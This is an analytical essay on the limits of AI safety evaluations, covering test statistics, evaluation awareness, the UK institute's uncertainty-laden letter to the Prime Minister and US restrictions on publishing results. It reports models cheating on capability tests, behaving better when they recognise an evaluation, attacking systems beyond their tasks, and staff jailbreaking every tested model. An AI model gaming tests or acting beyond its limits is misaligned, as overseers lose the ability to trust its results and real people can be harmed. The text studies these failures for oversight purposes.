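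Many tests involve only a few trials. According to AISI, experts who probe a model by hand usually try each scenario once. One attempt without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed it before. If the true success rate was 30 per cent, a tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70 per cent chance of seeing the model fail.

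All these figures assume independent trials, and trials of AI models seldom are independent. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each of them several times. A model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of repetition by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 30 scenarios with ten runs each. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth only 30, and the limit is 10 per cent. Testers cannot estimate *ρ* from a clean record, because they need some failures to see whether failures cluster. They have to borrow a value from earlier models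 that did fail.

Trials can also influence one another directly. In July 2026, some of the British institute's agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. A fault in the scoring software can affect every trial. If the software overlooks one kind of misbehaviour, none of the results will show it.

Runs in which the model refuses to do the task should not count as clean. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated scenarios to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. The study found "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, which leaves open whether the models would ever do it. Two of the models often refused to take part in the research. If a model refuses 100 of 300 tasks, testers have watched it do the work only 200 times, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate rises to 1.5 per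 cent.

A low failure rate is least reassuring when somebody is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method. The time skilled people need to defeat a safeguard is therefore a more useful measure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

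### Dangers and abilities that testers miss

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kinds of task in the test. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was not enough to judge the others. It also acknowledged that it could not yet test for some risks.

Gaps can also open unexpectedly. After the July incident, the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A report on any model the institute examined in between should list the cyber tests staff could not run.

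Some claims need a comparison that a test may not include. To show that a model helps novices carry out a cyberattack, researchers must compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. An early study by the institute and the security company Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages, and experts judged how well models performed the tasks in each. The study had no group working without a model. The institute concluded cautiously that models "may" help novices with a limited number of tasks.

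Testers cannot safely test for the worst harms directly. They cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, for example, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. They then have to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. To draw out abilities, which engineers call elicitation, they reword the instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on similar tasks or break the safeguards that stop it from helping. In 2024 AISI thought it was still a long way from being able to claim that it came close to the "ceiling" a determined user might reach. Its scores were therefore better read as the least a model could do than as the most.

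A test can overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may appear to solve a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test, so staff have to check how it succeeded before they credit it with the ability.

### Limited access and time

Testers who can only send a model questions can find out whether it refuses dangerous requests, but they will find it harder to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. To test this, AISI wanted developers to provide a version that does not refuse, let testers switch off other safeguards and train the model further, and share their own test results.

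More access also lets outsiders check a wider range of claims. Apollo Research is a British organisation that studies whether models deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it while working inside the company, and that the company would notice if the model reasoned about it.

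An outside evaluator with ten days and a way to send questions can help check the claim about tests. To check the others, they would also need training records, logs of the company's own use of the model, and evidence of how well its monitors work. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have extensive, long-term access inside developers. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it offers testing and monitoring itself. Even so, this list of evidence is useful to any institute that has to explain what it could not verify.

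To cope with short deadlines, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. This would give staff more weeks for testing, but any claim about the released model would then depend on how similar the two models are. AISI called the definition of similarity an open scientific question.

### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and if they behave differently as a result, the test shows little about how they usually behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

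This figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to a change in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises the company's methods, reports its finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

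*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions mentioned that the task measured behaviour. The previous version cheated in 57 and 53 per cent of runs respectively. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and its author calls it "very tentative". If the result holds more widely, tests of the newer model will make it look more honest than it is.

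Sometimes evaluators should conclude that a test has shown very little. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's intentions without substantial further experiments.

Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

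The institute is trying to make its tests harder to tell from ordinary work, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which developers use their models. More realistic tests should help for a while, but newer models may learn to recognise them too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy research organisation IAPS, recommends stronger safeguards after release, which would not depend on a model having behaved naturally in a test.

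### After the test

A test result applies to one version of a model. AISI thought that testers should reassess a model when its developer makes a large update, connects it to new tools such as web search, or lets customers train it further, and when outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities. The version of Mythos Preview that completed "Cooling Tower" appeared only a month after the model's launch, and anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version.

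Test results also depend on the setting. Suppose a model gives sensible answers to a tester's questions about medicines, and a company then builds it into an app for people with eating disorders. The app gives the model different instructions, and its users may hide their condition. The earlier test covered none of this. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that testing before release can catch some kinds of failure but cannot fully predict behaviour in complex social settings, and that competition gives companies a reason to release quickly.

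Even a perfect test would leave two problems. The British institute has no power to stop a release, so a developer can read an alarming result and release the model anyway. Developers of open-weight models also publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can download a copy and remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

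Suppose the institute finds in December that a closed model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack, and the developer blocks every such request. If open-weight models are six months behind, people will be able to download a model with the same ability by June. The December test cannot prevent this, but it can give hospitals, banks and software companies six months to repair their systems.

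### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The most detailed criticism of the British approach came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research organisation that later objected to the removal of bias from the national institute's remit. Its staff spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, and to safety experts in fields such as medicine. Its paper *Safety first?* (2024) concluded that evaluations have some value for exploring what models can do, but are not enough to determine whether models and the products built on them are safe.

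It gave three main reasons. Developers can manipulate the tests by training on the questions or by choosing convenient ones. Small changes to a model can have unpredictable effects and override its safety features, so a developer could submit one version and sell another. Safety also depends on where and how people use a system. A regulator assessing a new cancer drug knows roughly who will take it and for what, but a general-purpose model has no such intended use.

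By May 2024, three of the four leading developers had failed to give the national institute the access before release that it had requested. Testers who did get access could usually only send the model prompts, and could not examine its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law giving the national institute and other regulators access to models and training data, and the power to block a release. It argued that testing was "only meaningful" with such powers, and warned that an effective system could cost more than £100 million a year.

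The Ada Lovelace Institute's later study combined a literature review with interviews, and ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports a similar finding. By August 2025 the institute was asking the government to settle who defines "safe AI" and how officials could know that a system is safe, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

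The national institute had already conceded many of the technical points in its own papers. The disagreement is mainly about whether tests are worth much without the power to act on them. If tests cannot show that a model is safe, as the critique argues, that power is also harder to use than it sounds, because a regulator deciding whether to approve a model will often lack the evidence it needs. A power to block models would probably work best when a test has found a definite danger, because finding a danger is much stronger evidence than finding none.

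### The case for early warning

Tests can be useful without proving safety. The British institute's researchers found that the accuracy of leading models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Nobody could calculate the risk of an epidemic from this result, but it was a good reason to look more closely at biology before the next models arrived.

Many of the weaknesses described above matter less when testers compare models. If they put the same effort into each model, they may underestimate all of them by a similar amount and still see the improvement from one to the next. The comparison is less reliable if newer models recognise tests or cheat more often than older ones, so testers have to track those tendencies too.

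Safety tests can give early warning of a danger even when the estimate of how fast it is growing is wrong. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the institute cut its estimate of how long hacking ability takes to double from eight months to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It did not know whether the even faster progress of two later models was a new trend or a single jump. Ministers who had planned around the first estimate would have had less time than they expected, but they would have known of the danger, and repeated testing exposed the error within months.

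Developers can also act on a warning voluntarily. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies strengthening their safeguards in response to the institute's findings. This is the government's own account, and it does not give the number of weaknesses companies left unfixed. Still, it counts against the view that testing is meaningful only if the tester can block a release.

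The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* takes a middle position, that testing before release is necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. Developers would also release models in stages, monitor them in use, respond to incidents and seek fresh authorisation at intervals. A danger that testing missed would then do less damage, at least if the developer could still withdraw the model.

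### A statement of limits for one test

A statement of limits is a published account of what a test or an institute did not examine, could not show or has no power to do. The disclaimers of 2023 and 2024 are statements of limits for the institute as a whole. They apply equally to every model, so they do not help a reader judge how far to trust a particular result. A statement for a single test could be much more specific.

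Staff should write most of the statement of limits before the model arrives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evidence should be designed together with the claims it may have to support, because some information cannot be recovered later. Before the British institute, AISI, receives a model, it already documents and reviews the planned experiments and drafts the report, including the form its headline claims will take. It could draft the limits at the same time.

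The table contains a statement for an invented test of whether a model, working as an agent, interferes with computers outside its task.

| Part | What the institute would publish |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 300 trials, Model X did not try to act on any computer outside its task. On tasks like these, its failure rate is probably below 10 per cent. The limit would be 1 per cent if all the trials were independent, but they were not. |
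| Conditions | The institute tested the version of 2 November 2026, before release and with its safeguards on. Staff ran 30 simulated office and programming tasks ten times each, for up to four hours. They could read the model's written reasoning. |
| Gaps | The institute did not test longer tasks, languages other than English, several agents working together, or users who try to make the model misbehave. It did not see the training data. In 90 trials the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and the institute does not know how this affected the result. The test did not cover weapons, skill at hacking or products that other companies build on the model. The institute cannot stop or delay a release. |
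| Expiry date | 2 May 2027. The claim lapses earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, if someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities, or if it causes a serious incident on a task of this kind. |

The claim's figure of 10 per cent is cautious because it counts ten runs of the same task as one. If tests of earlier models had shown that results vary a lot between runs of the same task, the institute could justify a lower figure. Running 300 different tasks once each would support a stronger claim, but the institute would have to write more tasks.

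The list of gaps also shows an attacker or a careless developer where nobody has looked, so staff could describe a sensitive gap in general terms and give the details to the minister and the developer. They should not leave the gap out, because readers might then assume that the test had covered it. Even so, readers may not take in any of these warnings.

The claim has an expiry date even though the model's files do not change, because people keep finding new ways to use an old model. The six months in this example are a guess that the institute should revise as it learns how quickly its results go out of date. If the developer connects Model X to the web in January, the claim lapses that day, and the institute has to repeat the trials or mark the result as expired.

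## How people respond when an institute admits uncertainty

An institute that states its limits gives readers reasons to doubt it, and officials have often preferred to reassure the public. In the early 1990s British ministers said that beef was safe, although the cattle disease BSE was spreading and their scientific advisers thought the risk to people was remote but not zero. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. Lord Phillips's public inquiry reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied, but that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake because people felt betrayed when the announcement came.

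One disaster cannot show how people usually react to candour. Psychologists have tested this in experiments, mostly with statistics, vaccines and climate change.

### Uncertainty about a number

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a short text with a statistic on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The researchers repeated the main comparison on a national sample, with the analysis planned in advance, and got similar results.

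The last experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw different versions of a story about the UK's employment figures, and about 1,700 of them answered questions afterwards. A numerical range made the figure seem less certain, but the researchers found no significant loss of trust. These readers had chosen to read a BBC story and answer a survey about it, so people who distrust the BBC might react differently.

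A numerical range probably does less damage than a verbal caveat because readers can see how wrong the number might be. If they learn only that the figure could be "somewhat" higher or lower, they have to guess how much, and some will guess that it is badly wrong.

People also tend to assume that evidence is good unless someone tells them otherwise. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (2021), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of Covid-19. People who were told that the evidence was low quality trusted it 0.25 standard deviations less than people who were told nothing about its quality. This means that about 60 per cent of those told nothing trusted the evidence more than the average person who was told it was low quality. Labelling the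 evidence "high quality" made no significant difference. An AI institute that publishes a test result without describing the quality of the evidence may therefore receive more trust than the result deserves, and some of the trust it loses by being candid is unwarranted.

Forecasts are harder to qualify than statistics. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave a representative sample of Americans predictions about rising sea levels. Trust in the scientists rose when the prediction included a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when the text added that storm surges are unpredictable, so nobody could quantify the full effects. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that ranges and margins of error usually had a positive effect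 or none, while disagreement among experts tended to reduce people's confidence in what they read.

An institute can give a range for a model's failure rate in a test. Uncertainty in forecasts of AI progress is harder to communicate, because some of it has no clear bounds and experts disagree in public.

### Openness about drawbacks

In 2020, while Covid-19 vaccines were still in development, Petersen, Bor and colleagues showed more than 13,000 Danes and Americans different messages about a vaccine. Some were vague and reassuring, while others openly described either good or bad features of the vaccine. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021) reports that people who read about the bad features were less willing to have the vaccine, but trusted the health authorities more than people who read the vague messages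 did. The vague messages did not increase acceptance, and they left people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

A health authority's openness about uncertainty does harm if it leads fewer people to take a good vaccine. An AI institute faces a different risk because it is trying to get people to accept its warnings rather than to use a model. If it admits doubt about a warning, ministers may postpone acting on it.

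Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that a balanced message can earn more trust but persuade less. British participants read either a persuasive message or a balanced one that gave risks, benefits and the quality of the evidence. On Covid-19 vaccines, people trusted the two messages about equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. On nuclear power, they trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one were more likely to vote for nuclear power. People who started out neutral or opposed found the balanced message more trustworthy on both subjects, which gives an institute that wants sceptics to listen a particular reason to avoid campaigning.

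Candour matters most when the evidence later changes. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 British adults in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants heard a government representative describe a vaccine's effectiveness either with certainty or with the uncertainties included, and then received conflicting information. Trust in the government fell further among those who heard the certain version, by 0.34 standard deviations. The sample was small, but the result fits the history of BSE. It is relevant to an AI institute, which should expect to revise its findings often.

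Most of these experiments measured what people said minutes after reading one message, while an institute has to keep the public's trust for years. Several also come from overlapping groups of researchers at Cambridge, though the vaccine studies by Petersen and Batteux and the sea-level study do not.

No published study appears to have tested how people react when an AI institute admits that it may be wrong. Research on messages about AI risk has mostly examined other questions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in any case. The experiments did not vary how certain the warnings sounded.

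### Words that stand for probabilities

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90 per cent, and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what they understood by such words in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended.

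If scientists use a phrase to mean 90 per cent and a reader takes it to mean 70, the reader puts the chance that they are wrong at 30 per cent, three times what the scientists meant. In an earlier experiment, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people misread phrases such as "very likely" even when they could consult the official definitions. Writing the numbers into the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per cent)", worked better.

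Experts misunderstand one another in the same way. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote the estimate, meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and argued for giving such words numerical meanings.

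British intelligence analysts now use a scale called the "probability yardstick", which matches verbal terms to numerical ranges. A "realistic possibility" is a chance of roughly 40 to 50 per cent, "likely" is 55 to 75 and "highly likely" is 80 to 90. An AI institute whose readers include ministers and security officials could adopt the same scale, provided it printed the numbers each time it used the terms.

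### The letter of 29 November 2026

Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, signed the four-page letter to Andy Burnham on a Sunday. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham asked the institute to publish it the following afternoon, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday.

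De Zoete and Burnikell were most confident about the limitations of current safety techniques. A hurried reader could take "no reliable evidence" that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems as evidence that they will fail, which is a stronger claim. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend.

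De Zoete and Burnikell were much less sure about the future. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes them as saying that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that this seems to be speeding up development. Faisal reports their figures for Anthropic, where AI led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If AI did all of this work without people, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them.

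They ended the letter by saying that they were speaking before they were sure because clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explained that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Burnham quoted the institute fairly, reading its key sentence to the committee with "highly uncertain" intact. The Straits Times reports that he said it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. But in his own, bolder summary, he told MPs that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and his office's press release used that line without mentioning the institute's uncertainty.

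Journalists had little time to compare the press release with the letter. Downing Street posted the release at 15:14 and the letter ten minutes later. PoliticsHome had already published *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) at 14:58. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that the institute "is not certain". Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) appeared the next day.

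| Where the wording appeared | Wording | Change from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| De Zoete and Burnikell | They "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI "could advance faster" than control | |
| Burnham, quoting the letter | The same words | None |
| Burnham's summary | The world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | No doubt expressed, and a new image |
| ABC News, article | The institute believes this, "though is not certain" | Much weaker doubt |
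| PoliticsHome, headline | "AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It" | Keeps "could" but leaves out the doubt |
| Woollacott, headline | "AI could soon operate without human control" | Adds "soon" and describes a different danger |
| Faisal, headline | "AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight" | Turns a possibility into a fact |

"Not certain" can describe much less doubt than "highly uncertain". Someone who is 95 per cent sure of something is still not certain of it, while someone who is highly uncertain might put the chance at 30 or 70 per cent. The headline "AI could soon operate without human control" also goes beyond a claim about speed, because AI could advance faster than people's methods of control without soon escaping them.

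None of these headlines included the institute's doubt, and many people read only the headline. But headlines have to be short, and Self and Faisal quoted the doubt in full further down.

We cannot tell from the coverage whether admitting uncertainty reduced trust in the institute. Any effect would also be hard to separate from the effect of other news. At the same hearing, Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. Two days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

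### A better key sentence

The letter's key sentence was honest, but hardly any event could prove it wrong. That AI "could" outrun control is true whether the chance is 2 per cent or 90. The sentence gives no date, so a decade in which AI stayed under control would not count against it. Woollacott reports that elsewhere in the letter the institute gave measured figures for the growth of hacking ability, so it was willing to use numbers where it had them.

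Here is one way to write the sentence with a probability, a time span and a reason. The figures are invented.

> There is a realistic possibility (about 40 per cent) that by the end of 2028 a leading developer will fail to catch most of the serious faults in the work AI does for it, because AI is taking over that work faster than methods of checking it are improving. Our staff's estimates range from 20 to 65 per cent.

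Anyone with access, such as the developer's staff, could check the forecast by planting serious faults in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewers found. If the reviewers missed more than half, the event would have happened. A minister can use the range, unlike "highly uncertain", and the sentence people are most likely to quote includes the reason. The institute could also add the forecast to a published record and score it later.

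The new sentence covers less than the original. A developer might catch most faults and still miss the one that matters, so the institute would need several such forecasts to cover the risks that concern it. The 40 per cent figure would also be a judgement without a long record to support it. A newspaper might misreport the sentence as "40 per cent chance that AI escapes control". Even then, someone who read only the headline would know that the institute thought the outcome less likely than not.

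Probabilities can also help people decide. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc asked students whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those given the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those given only the predicted temperature. The students had many forecasts to learn from, so the result may not apply to a Prime Minister, who may get one letter a year.

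The institute need not guess how people will react to the new wording. It could show the old sentence, the new one and a version without any doubt to three random groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs about

16 ÷ *d*²

people. A difference in trust of 0.1 would be small but worth knowing about, and detecting it would take 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 in all. The researchers should also ask what probability each group took from the sentence, since people may trust a warning that they have misunderstood.

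### Trust and trustworthiness

Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that public bodies worry too much about how much people trust them. Other people give trust, while trustworthiness, which O'Neill explains as being honest, competent and reliable, is a quality of the person or body itself. Either can exist without the other. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff for decades, and people sometimes distrust an honest doctor.

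On this view, an institute should be trustworthy and give people the means to check whether it is, rather than simply try to raise its score in opinion polls. People can then trust it on some matters and not on others. Someone might reasonably rely on the British institute's measurements of hacking ability, for example, while doubting its forecasts.

Nearly all the experiments measured trust, but lower trust may be the right response when the public learns that an institute's tests miss dangers. A fall in trust is a problem when it goes further than the evidence justifies. An experiment could detect that only by comparing people's trust with the institute's record.

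O'Neill has also pointed out that people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises to take back unwanted goods. An institute can do this by publishing forecasts that each give a probability and a date, because critics then have a simple way to show that it was wrong.

Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) turned similar ideas into practical advice in *Five rules for evidence communication*. The UK letter and what surrounded it followed some of the rules better than others.

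1. **Inform, not persuade.** The letter briefed a Prime Minister, but he published it on the day he launched a campaign for an international agreement on AI. Many people will have met the institute's assessment as part of his case.
2. **Offer balance, but not false balance.** The primer gave both directions that progress could take. It did not pretend that they were equally likely.
3. **Disclose uncertainties.** De Zoete and Burnikell did this plainly, though without a number.
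4. **State the quality of the evidence.** They separated what they knew about present techniques from what they feared about later ones. They could also have graded the evidence for each claim.
5. **Pre-empt misinformation.** The institute could have added a sentence explaining that it was not predicting a loss of control.

The first rule is difficult for a body inside government to follow. Ministers are entitled to persuade, and in an emergency they should. An institute can keep its assessment separate from the minister's persuasion by publishing it a day before the minister responds. A day's gap would also have given reporters time to read the letter.

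### Can openness mislead people?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John questions whether openness always helps. Most people cannot check a scientific claim themselves, so they have to judge whether the scientists behind it followed proper standards. But their picture of how science works is often wrong. They may think, for example, that good scientists always agree, or that they never use their discretion in handling data. When openness lets people see how scientists normally work, they can conclude that something has gone wrong and reject a true claim.

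In 2009 somebody published more than a thousand emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. In one, a scientist described a way of combining temperature records as a "trick". He meant a clever technique, but many people thought he had admitted to fraud. Several inquiries found that the researchers had not falsified their results, though some of the inquiries criticised them for secrecy.

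If an AI institute published its staff's dissents, as an earlier section recommended, readers who expect experts to agree might decide that the institute was incompetent. Gustafson and Rice's findings on expert disagreement suggest that this worry is realistic.

But people's view of science can change. The Bank of England publishes split votes on interest rates, and few people now treat one as a scandal. An institute that regularly published its disagreements, including minor ones, could help readers learn that disagreement is normal. If it kept them secret and one leaked during a crisis, readers would see both the disagreement and the attempt to hide it.

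Concealment also requires someone to decide which truths the public would misunderstand, and in an institute that would often be the person who made the mistake. John's argument gives outsiders no way to tell whether an official is keeping quiet to protect the public or the institute.

His argument is more persuasive as a warning about how to be open. O'Neill similarly argues that releasing information does little good if its audience cannot understand or assess it. An institute that publishes a dissent should explain what the two sides agreed on and whether the disagreement affects its advice.

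### People who exploit doubt

In 1969 an executive at the American cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Scientists had good evidence that smoking caused cancer, but the industry could delay regulation by stressing what remained unknown. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how a small group of scientists later used the same tactic to oppose action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

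A developer or government that opposed a new rule could quote "highly uncertain" from the UK letter in the same way. President Trump has already rejected international limits on AI, and wrote in September that the only guardrail it needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News. People who want stricter rules can also exploit doubt, by treating anything the institute cannot rule out as likely.

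Hiding the doubt would not protect the institute for long, because opponents can also exploit exaggeration. In 2007 the IPCC reported that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific basis, and the panel withdrew it in January 2010. It was one error in a very long report, but critics used it to attack all the panel's work.

A better defence is to show whether the doubt affects the decision. Suppose the failure described in the rewritten sentence would cost society 50 billion, and a safeguard would prevent half of that loss. If the safeguard costs 1 billion, it is worth having whenever the chance of the failure is above

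1 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 4 per cent

The staff's estimates ran from 20 to 65 per cent. Even the lowest supports the safeguard, so their disagreement is not a reason to reject it. If the safeguard cost 10 billion, however, the break-even chance would be 40 per cent. Some of the estimates would then be too low to justify it, and an opponent could fairly cite the disagreement.

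## Who controls what is published and how results are used

Staff need permission to publish their doubts, however carefully they word them. No law obliges the British or American institute to release its findings, so the public sees only what each government allows. The British institute's letter of November 2026 became public because the Prime Minister asked for it. Five months earlier, American officials had told their centre to stop publishing.

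### How the American centre stopped publishing

The American centre had always published by choice. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it models to test but did not provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It released some results anyway, including reports of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

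Stanciuc reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department deleted a web page describing its testing agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and never explained why. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* identifies one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked developers to keep new models from British testers. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

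The centre had no settled leader who could object. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had lost the director's job in April after four days because of his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. An official said that Fall's appointment was "always intended to be temporary", and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still had not done so in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Arvind Raman was running both the centre and its parent institute, NIST, which he had taken charge of only at the end of June.

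Two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to examine because no published document sets out who can change a report or hold it back.

### The classified test and the unpublished framework

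Executive Order 14409, which appears in full in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a new process for examining models. It has four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
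3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using it to create a licence for AI models. The Commerce Department, which had run the government's testing until then, is only consulted. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned to a new group work that the centre was already doing.

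The order gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework, the detailed rules for steps 2 to 4. The White House met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August staff went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

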